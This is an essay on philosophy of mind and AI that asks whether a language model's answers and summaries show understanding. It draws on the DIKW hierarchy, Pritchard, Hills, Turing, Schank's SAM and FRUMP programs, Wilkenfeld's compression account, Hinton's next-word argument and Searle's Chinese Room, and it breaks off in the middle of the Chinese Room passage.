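# Answers, summaries and understanding: what an AI system's output shows about what it comprehends

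## What "data", "information", "knowledge" and "understanding" mean

AI systems can summarise a scientific paper, answer questions about it, give a talk on it and prove theorems that no person had proved before. Most of these systems are language models. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then train them further to be useful. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether doing these things amounts to understanding, even when they agree on exactly what a system can do. The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on a machine's summary instead of reading the paper. Some think that understanding is nothing more than answering and summarising well. Others think a machine could get every answer right and understand nothing. A third group wants to know how the machine produced its answers before deciding.

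"The model has the information", "it knows the answer" and "it understands the paper" are at least three different claims, though people treat them as one. Data are recorded symbols or measurements, apart from their meaning. Information is data from which someone able to interpret them can learn something about the world. Knowledge is a truth that someone holds for good reasons. Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, good enough to say what would follow if something were different. Other people define these terms differently. In the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), Martin Frické mentions a survey in which 45 researchers supplied 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge.

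### The ladder from data to wisdom

The best-known ordering of these terms comes from management science. In a short 1989 article, *From Data to Wisdom*, the systems theorist Russell Ackoff ranked data lowest, followed by information, knowledge, understanding and wisdom. Most later writers drop understanding and draw the other four as a pyramid, called DIKW after their initials.

Ackoff defined data as symbols that represent properties of objects and events. An unmanned weather station that records the highest and lowest temperature each day produces data. The average temperature for July, calculated from those readings, is information when it answers someone's question. Ackoff thought data and information differ in function, not structure. Knowledge in his scheme is know-how, which lets a person turn information into instructions and so control a system. Philosophers mostly use the word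 to mean knowing *that* something is so. Wisdom adds judgement about what is worth doing. Ackoff believed that people would never be able to give wisdom to automata, so he drew the line between people and machines there, one level above understanding. He also estimated that the average human mind is forty percent data, thirty percent information, twenty percent knowledge and ten percent understanding, with virtually no wisdom. Frické suspects that he made these figures up.

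In *The knowledge pyramid* (2009), Frické calls the whole hierarchy unsound and finds a central logical error in it. The hierarchy derives information from data by selection and calculation. But data describe single cases, such as one dangerous rattlesnake, and no finite number of such reports entails "All rattlesnakes are dangerous", which is surely information. Frické's ISKO entry adds a second case. The mass of the electron is information about something that nobody observes directly, so it cannot have started as data in Ackoff's sense. Even recording data requires knowledge. When a needle on a dial points to 2, one needs a theory of how voltmeters work to record "the voltage is 2 volts". Data therefore depend on knowledge as well as the other way round.

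This is a good objection to the pyramid as an account of where knowledge comes from. But the step from many snakes to all snakes is just as invalid for a herpetologist as for a program, and herpetologists still learn about snakes. So the objection doesn't show that a program given only recorded text is stuck at the pyramid's lowest level. We can also still use the words to name different relations someone can have to a record.

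### Who holds a sentence

In an invented case, a woman whose house has burned down pastes the fire investigator's report into a chatbot and asks what started the fire. The chatbot replies, "The fire started inside the kitchen wall, where a loose wiring connection overheated."

As data, the reply is a string of characters. A server stores it as numbers, and it could also be printed in ink on paper. It is data even if nobody can read it.

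The text is information to anyone who can take it as telling them something about the house. The woman can, but a neighbour who reads no English can't, even if he has the same marks on his screen. It is harder to say whether the text is information to the chatbot. On one view, the words are about a wall and a wire only because people read them that way, just as a road sign is about a town only for those who read signs. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means the property of being about something.

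To count as knowledge, the sentence must be true and someone must believe it for good reasons. The investigator, who saw the charred connection, knows the cause. The woman probably does too, as long as the chatbot reliably reports what documents contain. If it had instead garbled the report and named the right cause by luck, she would have a true belief, but most philosophers would deny that she had knowledge. The chatbot itself knows the cause only if it has beliefs.

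Understanding requires more than knowledge. The investigator can say what would have happened if the connection had been tight. She can also explain that the circuit breaker never cut the power because an ordinary breaker reacts to too much current, and a loose joint can get very hot at an ordinary current. The woman may know what started the fire without being able to say any of this. The chatbot might produce the explanation about the breaker if she asked, but someone would then have to decide how much that shows about what the chatbot understands.

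The sentence is the same string of characters in every case. The cases differ in how someone or something relates to it, and you can't tell that from the string alone.

The usual account of knowledge, which goes back to Plato, has three conditions, and Frické lists them: a person knows that p if p is true, the person believes p, and the person has justification for the belief. Belief is required because a claim can be true and well supported by evidence without anybody knowing it. An unread archive may contain proof that a convicted man was innocent, but nobody knows that he was until someone reads the proof and accepts it. Philosophers have loosened other parts of the account, but their versions still require somebody to accept the claim. Some recognise a "weak" knowledge, which is true belief without the justification. There is also public knowledge, for which a community's acceptance replaces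 one person's belief.

Whether an AI system can hold beliefs is controversial, according to Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by a team from philosophy, psychology and computer science that does not pursue the question further. One reason for doubt comes from the game of twenty questions. Murray Shanahan and colleagues observe in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not settled on one. When the player gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names something that fits its replies so far, and it may name something else if the player regenerates that last reply. A person who plays fair has a belief about what she picked, whereas the chatbot, as Shanahan and colleagues describe it, plays the part of someone who has one. The example has less force against systems that keep private notes, since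 they could write the object down at the start. Other philosophers think researchers could test whether a model has beliefs. In *Standards for belief representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that, to count as a belief, an internal state would have to be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects, and guide the model's output.

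Much of this matters less for understanding. Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, which would again require beliefs, but Chen and colleagues point out that such accounts can be applied to machines by replacing beliefs with other internal representations that have the same causal or explanatory content. A person may then doubt that a system believes or knows anything and still wonder whether it understands how wiring starts fires.

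### Knowing why and understanding why

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists three uses of the verb "understand". One can understand *that* a meeting starts at two, which is hardly more than knowing it. One can understand *why* something happened. And one can understand a subject matter, such as a theory or a president's politics, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Someone who says that a chatbot understood a paper usually means this third kind, which includes understanding why many things in the paper are so. A familiar example of the gap between knowledge and understanding is the student who has memorised many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little.

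Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher who works on knowledge, uses a case about a house fire to distinguish knowing why something happened from understanding why. A small boy comes home with his family to find that their house has burned down, and asks why. His father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire (in Grimm's retelling, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, a fire chief tells him). The boy believes the answer, which comes from a reliable source in words he can follow, and in that sense he knows why the house burned down. But Pritchard writes that he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire", and so does not understand why it burned down.

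Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a similar example about morals. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that someone accepts from a trustworthy authority that it is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods. She may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers rear under better conditions. She would then have the right conclusion and the right reason for it, but be unable to apply them to new cases.

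The boy may know less than Pritchard thinks. If he has no idea how wiring could cause a fire, it isn't clear that he grasps "because of faulty wiring" well enough to believe it rather than merely be willing to repeat it, and if he doesn't believe it, he doesn't know why the house burned down. Grimm raises this doubt, but his main reply accepts that the boy knows the cause and questions the conclusion Pritchard draws. He argues that one can know a cause either by assenting to a true sentence that names it or by grasping the dependence itself. Similarly, someone who learns from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth, and can even accept on trust that it is necessary, without seeing that the sum could not have come out otherwise. For Grimm, understanding is still a kind of knowledge, but its object is a relation in the world, and the sentence describing that relation comes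 afterwards.

I need not be knowledge of a special kind, others would say, or not knowledge at all.

 

Whichever way that argument goes, the boy can answer correctly if a friend asks him why his house burned down. So someone can correctly answer a why-question without understanding why, at least when somebody else has supplied the answer. This bears directly on machines, because a summary is very often an answer of that sort.

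Understanding also comes in degrees, which knowledge mostly does not. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because of the Sun's gravity. In a classroom, the child may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same reply would fall short in an undergraduate astrophysics seminar, where the standard is higher, and the seminar student would fall short before a panel of experts. Whether an AI system understands a paper therefore depends on the standard applied, and the reader of an abstract will want a different standard from a journal referee.

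For a yardstick that can do some work, Hills's article *Understanding Why* (2016) is the best place to look. She holds that someone who understands why a thing is so can, in suitable circumstances, do six things. Put in terms of the fire, they can:

1. follow an explanation of why the house burned down when someone else gives it;
2. explain in their own words why it burned down;
3. conclude, from the information that a connection was loose and overheating, that the house burned down or probably did;
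4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the facts differ a little, such as a loose connection inside a sealed steel box;
5. give the right explanation when they learn that the house burned down;
6. give the right explanation of a similar but different event, such as a fire in a barn full of damp hay.

Pritchard's boy manages the fifth, because someone has told him the explanation, and perhaps a thin version of the second. He can't manage the fourth or the sixth. These two matter most, because nobody can meet them by repeating what they have heard unless they have also heard about the new case. A boy is unlikely to have done so, but a system trained on much of the written record may well have, and tests of such systems have to allow for this.

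### Evidence of understanding and what constitutes it

Hills's six abilities are all things that a person does, and doing them could be either evidence of understanding or what understanding consists in. So even if a system does all six, it may be unclear whether it understands. A high temperature is evidence of an infection, but a person can have one without being infected. Having three straight sides, by contrast, is what makes a closed figure a triangle. According to Chen and colleagues, AI researchers who credit a system with understanding based on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) often leave it unclear whether they treat the performance as evidence of understanding or as understanding itself.

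They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION contains no observations and computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance, so LOOK-UP's observed distances can be more accurate. On a particular hypothetical test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%.

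Two scientists agree on all these results. Dr Benchmark thinks that doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks that scores are only indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION, because its inner workings capture something about why the distances come out as they do. Running the same test again could not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the scores.

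Chen and colleagues sort the possible accounts of understanding into two families. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, while on an ability-based account it consists in what the system can do. Either kind of account can also include what they call etiological or phenomenological requirements. An etiological requirement is that the representation or ability came about through the right causal connection with the thing understood. A phenomenological requirement is that the system has certain feelings or subjective experiences.

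A model-based account favours EQUATION, which contains the dependence of distance on time, whereas LOOK-UP has only a list of pairs. An ability-based account favours LOOK-UP if it considers only the raw score, but EQUATION if it counts the ability to deal with new cases. Asked about 2.5 seconds, for which the table has no entry, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing useful. Pritchard's boy is like a LOOK-UP with one row. Dr Benchmark's position is therefore only the crudest version of the ability-based account. Adding a requirement about history makes the comparison less clear. If somebody measured LOOK-UP's entries, they tie it to actual falling objects, though it could then understand at most something narrow, and nobody has said where EQUATION came from. A requirement about experience does not separate the two.

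EQUATION has its own weakness, because its formula is strictly false of anything that falls through air. A false belief cannot be knowledge, but philosophers dispute whether it can be part of understanding, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both sides. Linda Zagzebski thinks a simplified, strictly untrue belief about how fast things fall can give people more understanding than the far more complicated truth. Catherine Elgin goes further, with the example of a seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes. Biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape, yet the child plainly has some grasp of evolution. Pritchard's answer about idealised laws is that a scientist can use one without believing it to be true, and so need not hold a false belief. That answer is harder to apply to Elgin's child,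 who does believe the false claim. If Elgin is right, a false sentence in a machine's summary does not by itself show that the machine understood nothing, any more than a true one shows that it understood.

Model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding both have problems. Someone who holds a model-based account has to specify which internal properties count as understanding, then find them with techniques that are often unreliable. Having those properties may not be enough either. Few would say that a man understands Newton's law of gravitation if his brain demonstrably encodes the law but he misapplies it whenever he meets it. Someone who holds an ability-based account has to infer a general ability from a finite number of observed successes. If EQUATION does well on objects that fall in a vacuum, it is unclear whether it understands falling objects or only medium-sized objects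 in a vacuum. Scores can also mislead when developers have tuned a system to the test.

In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) point out that adding a little noise to a picture can make an image-recognition program that passed its test label the picture differently. They conclude that researchers should probe a system repeatedly instead of relying on any single pass-or-fail test, and pay as much attention to where it fails as to where it succeeds. That seems like good advice. Their further claim that only probes in natural language can establish a machine's understanding is much less convincing, because it rules out in advance the evidence that Dr Decode wants to collect.

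The distinction matters outside philosophy, for example in interpreting exam results. Chen and colleagues discuss the American bar exam, on which the language model GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. Licensing bodies accept a high score from a law student as good evidence of legal understanding because people who score well also tend to have abilities and experience that the exam doesn't test directly, such as being able to handle new cases. The same inference may hold for a machine, but that has to be shown with evidence other than the score. This is also true of every informal test that people use on one another, including asking for a summary.

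Chen and colleagues also ask anyone who claims that S understands T to specify S and T. S could be a trained model by itself, the model with access to documents and tools, or the model together with the person prompting it. In the case of the fire, the model has the investigator's report only if someone pastes it in. The woman and the chatbot may understand the fire together even if neither would alone, because she knows the house and it can explain loose joints.

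### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" before replacing each piece with a number. The model turns each number into a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as encoding the token's possible meanings, and passes the lists through a series of layers that adjust them in light of the preceding text. If "baseball" appears earlier, the list for "bat" may lose the features related to animals. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure, building the reply one token at a time. The model draws on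 two stores, its internal memory and its context window. Internal memory is what the model retains from training, in the form of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model first learns to predict the next token across enormous quantities of text, and then to follow instructions, produce replies that human raters prefer and, in many recent systems, write out some working before it answers. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, which includes the user's question, any document the user has pasted in and the reply so far. When the chatbot told the woman about her kitchen wall, the wall and the loose connection came from the context window, since no training text could have mentioned them. The English came from internal memory, as would anything it went on to tell her about circuit breakers, unless the investigator had covered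 that too. With a famous paper, the two stores overlap. The paper's text is in the context window, but internal memory may also retain parts of it, along with reviews, lecture notes and arguments about it. A reader who has only the finished summary usually cannot tell which store a given sentence came from.

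## The view that a system which answers and summarises well understands

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a paper, then gets good answers to ten hard questions about it, will probably conclude that the chatbot understood the paper. Teachers reach the same conclusion about students on the same grounds. Some philosophers and computer scientists think both conclusions are equally sound. Some of them think understanding consists in answering well, while others think only that nobody has better evidence of understanding.

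### Turing's oral examination

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave this view its classic form. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing pointed out that examiners often use a single-player version of the game, the viva voce or oral examination, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

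Turing was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing imagined an examiner questioning such a machine about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's genial Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to it. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, and Christmas is special.

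To pass this examination, the candidate has to do more than recite a sonnet. The answers must combine metre, the associations of winter, a character from a novel and the difference between a typical day and an exceptional one, in reply to a question that nobody is likely to have asked before. Hills similarly requires a person who understands to draw the right conclusion when the facts have changed. Jefferson had called the mere signalling of feelings "an easy contrivance". Turing thought the phrase fitted a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but doubted that Jefferson would apply it to a machine that kept giving answers like these.

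Turing's other argument concerns how people judge whether others think. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Rather than hold each other to that standard, people adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no good reason not to extend it to machines.

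This is a good argument against demanding certainty. But people have more than conversation to go on when they credit a stranger with understanding, because the stranger has the same kind of brain and learned to talk in much the same way. A machine that gives equally good answers lacks that background. A defender of Turing can reply that the background matters only because it helps us predict how someone would answer questions we haven't asked, and that we can ask a machine those questions. Each new question the machine handles makes parroting a less likely explanation, unless someone has stored a sensible reply to everything in advance, as the philosopher Ned Block later imagined.

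### Answering questions about a story

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale University wrote programs that read short texts and answered questions about them. Wendy Lehnert, a member of the group, claimed in her 1977 thesis that answering questions is the strongest possible demonstration of understanding, because an examiner can devise a question about any aspect of a text. A person who summarises a text, by contrast, can leave out whatever they failed to follow.

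One of the programs was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. A script is a stored description of the usual events in a routine, such as eating out or taking a bus, in order. *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) gives a story that SAM processed. John goes to a restaurant. The hostess seats him and hands him a menu, the waiter comes to the table, and John orders lobster. The service is quick. He leaves a large tip and goes. When Lehnert asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster". It also answered that John had paid the bill and had "probably" enjoyed the lobster. The story doesn't mention him eating or paying the bill.

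SAM got these answers by filling the gaps in the story from its restaurant script:

1. It matched each sentence to an event in the script.
2. It linked each event to the next with a causal chain, in which every action brings about a state and every state makes the next action possible. Where the story skipped something, SAM copied the missing links from the script. Between the hostess handing over the menu and the waiter's arrival, for instance, it inserted John reading the menu and the waiter noticing him at the table.
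3. To say what happened when the hostess gave John a menu, it returned the stretch of the chain from that event to the next one in the story.
4. To answer a "why" question, it used a short hierarchy of goals. Eating stood at the top. Below it came the main steps, which were going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and below those came small acts such as getting a menu. John went to the restaurant so that he could eat. The hostess gave him a menu so that he could order. He paid after the meal, when eating no longer lay ahead, so SAM moved along to the next step and answered that he paid so that he could leave.

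Lehnert also wanted SAM's answers to be helpful. "No" is a correct reply to "Did the waiter give John a menu?", but SAM replied that the hostess had given him one. In the script, a customer always gets a menu, but who brings it can vary. Lehnert's rule was that a question is normally about the part that can vary, so SAM treated this one as being about who brought the menu.

A human reader also assumes that John ate the lobster, using general knowledge about restaurants, because the text doesn't say so. So SAM's method is at least a plausible sketch of part of comprehension. But it had severe limits, which Lehnert described. If John's chair collapses, he breaks his wrist and he sues the restaurant, any reader can explain why he sued, but restaurant scripts contain no collapsing chairs. She called the general problem of linking unusual events to their consequences "far from resolved".

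Lance Miller of IBM reviewed *The Process of Question Answering* (1978), the book that came out of Lehnert's thesis. He admired how well it showed the work that goes into interpreting a question. "Do you have a match?" is a request for a light, while "Do you have a hangover?" asks about someone's health, though the two have the same form. But Miller complained that the book contained almost no performance data and that most of its examples were trivial, so nobody could tell where the system's limits lay. This is a serious gap by Lehnert's own standard. She rated question-answering highly as a test of understanding because an examiner can ask anything, and a few questions chosen by the system's designer don't show how it would handle questions it wasn't prepared for.

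A later attempt to measure such programs had the same problem. Butler, Baker and colleagues (1990), in *Benchmarking Text Understanding Systems to Human Performance*, collected texts and questions that six programs, including SAM, could handle and made them into a 48-question reading test. They gave it to more than 300 American pupils in the sixth, eighth and eleventh grades to find out what level of human reader the programs matched. They deliberately considered only the answers, not how the programs had produced them. But a pupil who does well on the test can usually answer similar questions, whereas one of the programs, JULIP, could read only a single text and answer three questions about it.

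### Summarising the news

Butler and colleagues left out another Yale program, FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program), because it summarised stories but didn't answer questions about them. FRUMP's task was harder than SAM's in one respect, because its stories came straight from the United Press International (UPI) news wire and were new to both the program and its programmers. In *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, Gerald DeJong (1979) defined understanding a text as building an unambiguous representation of its meaning that contains none of its words and includes the events and causes the text implies.

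FRUMP used 48 "sketchy scripts", each covering one kind of news event and listing only its most important details. When UPI reported in June 1978 that a tremor had shaken buildings in Greece, FRUMP selected its earthquake script, which has slots for the place, the magnitude, the damage, the dead and the injured. It then searched the article for words that could fill those slots and skipped most of the rest, which let it keep up with the news wire without an elaborate analysis of English grammar. The resulting record contained Greece, 6.3 on the Richter scale and three people hurt, and a separate program turned it into two short English sentences. Because the record contained no English, the group could also generate summaries in French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. DeJong noted that the article's first sentence gave neither the magnitude nor the number of people hurt, so copying it would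 not have produced an adequate summary.

On 5 April 1979 DeJong ran FRUMP on the news wire for 24 hours, and 368 items arrived. He judged that 100 of them weren't news articles and that another 147 didn't describe the kind of routine event that a script can cover. FRUMP had the right script for 29 of the remaining 121 and processed 11 of those correctly, which is 38% of the stories it had a script for, 9% of those that scripts could in principle cover and 3% of everything that came in. Of the other 18 stories it had the right script for, it missed 13, got a detail wrong in two and applied the wrong script to three. DeJong thought FRUMP had done quite well, because routine events made up only about a third of the wire that day instead of the usual half, and its scripts covered a smaller share of them than usual. He reported that on an ordinary day it handled about 10% of all stories correctly.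 He estimated that it would have got twice as many stories right without the gaps in its vocabulary, which was only about 1,100 words.

FRUMP's worst errors were fluent summaries of the wrong event, which misled readers in a way that skipped stories did not. In March 1979 UPI reported that a bomb had exploded in Jerusalem at about the time Egypt and Israel were signing their peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP had a script for agreements but none for bombings, and it reported that Egypt and Israel had agreed to a treaty. This was true but omitted the bomb. DeJong's group added an explosion script and a few words of vocabulary, and on a second run FRUMP reported an explosion in Jerusalem that had injured several people.

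UPI also reported that Arab states had pledged $13 million to help Idi Amin, then president of Uganda, fight off an invasion from Tanzania. FRUMP's summary was that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania, which reversed the direction of the invasion. The word "pledged" was missing from its dictionary. After somebody added it, FRUMP produced "Arab nations have given Idi Amin 13000000 dollars in aid". DeJong counted this version as a success, although the report said only that the money had been promised.

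None of this counts against judging by performance. Anyone who compared FRUMP's summaries with the articles could see that it understood little, without looking inside the program. The philosopher John Searle criticised the Yale programs for a different reason. He thought that even perfect answers would not have shown understanding.

### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld 2019) gives a reason to think that summarising is more central to understanding than its usual treatment as a convenient classroom test suggests. Wilkenfeld notes that on the day of an exam, his logic students can sometimes recite more facts about logic than he can. They may have memorised a derivation of 20 or 30 steps, whereas he remembers a few basic facts and rules and can rebuild the derivation from them. One student a year behind him in graduate school had memorised an entire proof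 in order to write it out quickly, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding consists in having this kind of compact core and being able to rebuild the rest from it. More exactly, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses is not useful in a logic exam.

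An example shows how much compression there can be. Suppose someone drops a ball in a vacuum and lists how far it has fallen after each hundredth of a second, for ten seconds. The list has 1,000 distances, the longest 490.5 metres. Recording each one to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre takes 26 bits (binary digits), because 490.5 metres is about 49 million hundredths of a millimetre and 26 bits can distinguish about 67 million values. The whole table therefore takes 26,000 bits.

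EQUATION's formula gives the same distances. With distances in metres and times in seconds, half of g is 4.905, so the formula can be typed in 11 characters as d=4.905*t*t. At the usual 8 bits per character it takes 88 bits, so it is about 1/295 as long as the table.

| Stored record | Size in bits | Distances someone can recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 distances | 26,000 | Those 1,000 |
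| The average distance | 26 | None |
| d=4.905*t*t | 88 | Those 1,000 and any others |

A fair count would also include the instructions for using the formula, such as which times to put in and how to round the results. If those took another hundred characters, the total would be 888 bits, still about a twenty-ninth the size of the table. A list ten times as long would take 260,000 bits, but the formula would stay the same length.

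The average is shorter than the formula, but nobody could recover any entry from it. If only shortness mattered, a blank page would be the best summary of any paper. The full table returns every entry but compresses nothing, and it has no entry for 12 seconds, for which the formula gives about 706 metres. Wilkenfeld thinks real understanding requires applying what one already has to new cases, so what matters is how much a person can produce compared with how much they have to store. By that measure, EQUATION does much better than LOOK-UP.

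Real measurements contain errors. Minimum description length, the theory of data compression that Wilkenfeld borrows, allows for them by adding the length of the rule to the length of the corrections needed to recover the exact measurements. If each measured distance could be off by up to a millimetre either way, there would be 201 possible errors, so each correction would fit in 8 bits, and the rule and the corrections together would take 88 + 8,000 = 8,088 bits. A complicated curve through every point would need no corrections, but it would reproduce the errors, and its predictions for new times would be worse.

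We can apply the same standard to a summary in words. UPI reported that the US Surgeon General had spent three hours in Havana with Cuba's health minister, and FRUMP's summary was "The United States has met with Cuba". A reader can't recover anything about health from that. But the group hoped to use FRUMP to forecast international crises by counting friendly and hostile acts between countries, and DeJong judged the summary adequate for that purpose because it kept the two countries and the fact that they had met. On Wilkenfeld's account, the summary can be a good compression for a crisis forecaster even though it is useless to a doctor.

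An obvious objection is that a file-compression program also shortens a text and can then restore every character of it. ZIP programs do this by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, and nobody thinks they understand the files. Wilkenfeld discusses a similar case, in which someone memorises a proof by remembering a rule for a run of similar symbols and learning the rest by brute force. He agrees that this wouldn't help anyone understand the proof, but replies that his account concerns persons. A person could hardly store a proof in that way, and the kinds of compression that people find useful generally come with understanding.

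That reply doesn't help someone who wants to know about machines, because it excludes them without explaining what they lack. His definition contains a better reply, since it requires the information that someone generates to be useful and to be about the thing understood. A ZIP program given the table of distances returns the same 1,000 numbers but can never supply the distance at 12 seconds, because it has compressed a string of characters and has no rule about falling. Likewise, it can restore the text of a scientific paper exactly but can't answer a question whose answer isn't printed there.

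But anyone who accepts this better reply must also accept that a program that held a short and accurate core, and used it to answer new questions about the paper, would meet every part of the definition except being a person. Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a cognitive state of persons and doesn't extend the account to machines, though he does consider people who rely on them. He thinks a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her theory, but someone who knows only which button starts a program that makes predictions understands very little. By the same reasoning, the woman with the fire report doesn't come to understand the fire just because her chatbot can explain it.

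Other philosophers have since built on the idea. *Compressing Graphs* (2023), by Morales Carbonell, combines it with the older view that understanding means seeing how things fit together. The paper treats what a person understands as a network of connections that they can compress.

### Predicting the next word

Compression also bears on language models, because a program that predicts well can compress well. If a predictor gives the next word a probability p, an efficient code can record that word in about log₂(1/p) bits. Take the sentence "The breaker stayed on because the current through the loose joint was normal." A predictor that has only counted phrases may predict "high" as the last word, since people often write that a current was too high, and might give "normal" a probability of 1/64. Recording "normal" then takes 6 bits. A predictor that captures how breakers work could give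 it a probability of 1/2, so recording it would take 1 bit.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models, thinks a system must understand text to predict it very well. He made the argument in a late 2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. A big table of phrases is enough to predict words moderately well, for example by guessing "chips" after "fish and". Hinton said that critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only string likely words together, have this sort of table in mind. But he argued that to predict the next word as well as possible, a system has to follow what the speaker means, and "the only way it can do that is by understanding what was said". This is clearest when the next word begins the answer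 to a question, since a system that misunderstood the question would predict badly.

In the same interview, Hinton argued that the models can't simply be large phrase tables. The biggest have about a trillion connections, he said, and train on trillions of examples, so training has to compress a great deal of knowledge into relatively little space. In a lecture in January 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises, he said that the models don't store sentences, but turn them into features and generate sentences again when needed. This is very close to Wilkenfeld's idea of a compact core from which a person can rebuild the rest, although Hinton readily applies it to machines.

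Hinton's argument works best for a perfect predictor, and no actual model is one. Training lowers a model's average error by any available means, including recalling an electrician's manual that contains almost the same sentence about the breaker. So a model may have had to learn how breakers work, or may have used a simpler method, and its average error over all text doesn't show which. xmousia (2025), a website that analyses metaphors for AI, similarly criticises Hinton's claim that training "forces" models to understand for turning a statistical correlation into a causal claim about consciousness. The objection to "forces" is fair, since training may strongly favour understanding without guaranteeing it. But the argument Hinton gave Mounk is about following what somebody has said, and it doesn't need any premise about consciousness.

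Hinton also believes that current models are conscious. He said so in June 2026 on a podcast described in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, which calls him "very much an outlier" in his field on that point. On the same podcast, he gave a shorter argument about understanding than the one he gave Mounk. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him: "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question." Pritchard's boy and LOOK-UP both show that this is false for a single question. But Hinton was describing a system that correctly answers *any* question it is asked. SAM could answer questions about a restaurant but none about a collapsing chair. The wider the range of questions a system gets right, the harder it is to explain its success by a prepared script or table.

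A theory by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind gives one reason to think that large models have gone beyond their stored examples. As Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* describes it, models improve at separate language skills as they grow, and also combine those skills in ways that their training text is unlikely to have contained. This is plausible because a thousand skills yield about 41 billion sets of four. If each set could be paired with any of a thousand topics, there would be 41 trillion combinations, far more than the number of short passages in a training text of several trillion words. A model that handles such combinations reliably can't be looking most of them up. It could still be combining shallow tricks in new ways, so the theory makes parroting less likely but doesn't settle how well the model grasps each skill.

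## The view that a machine can answer correctly and understand nothing

Searle's objection to the Yale programs concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) says that mental states such as beliefs and desires have it. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a craving for a hamburger is about hamburgers. A vague anxiety about nothing in particular is also a mental state, but it has no intentionality. This technical term covers much more than doing things on purpose. Both an intention to buy bread and a fear of spiders have intentionality.

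Words, maps and road signs have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who make and read them. Something has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone having to interpret it. Most people assume that their own thoughts have it, since a woman alone on an island can think about her sister even if nobody interprets her. Searle believed that people and animals have original intentionality, and that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it.

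### The Chinese Room

Searle attacked what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program thereby explains how people understand them. He used Schank's work as his example, though he noted that Schank might not hold this view. Searle had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

In Searle's version of a restaurant story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story doesn't tell us. If the man is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, readers will answer yes. Schank's programs could answer questions like this, as SAM did about John's lobster.

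Searle then imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to them, but he understands the English stories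 and not a word of the Chinese ones.

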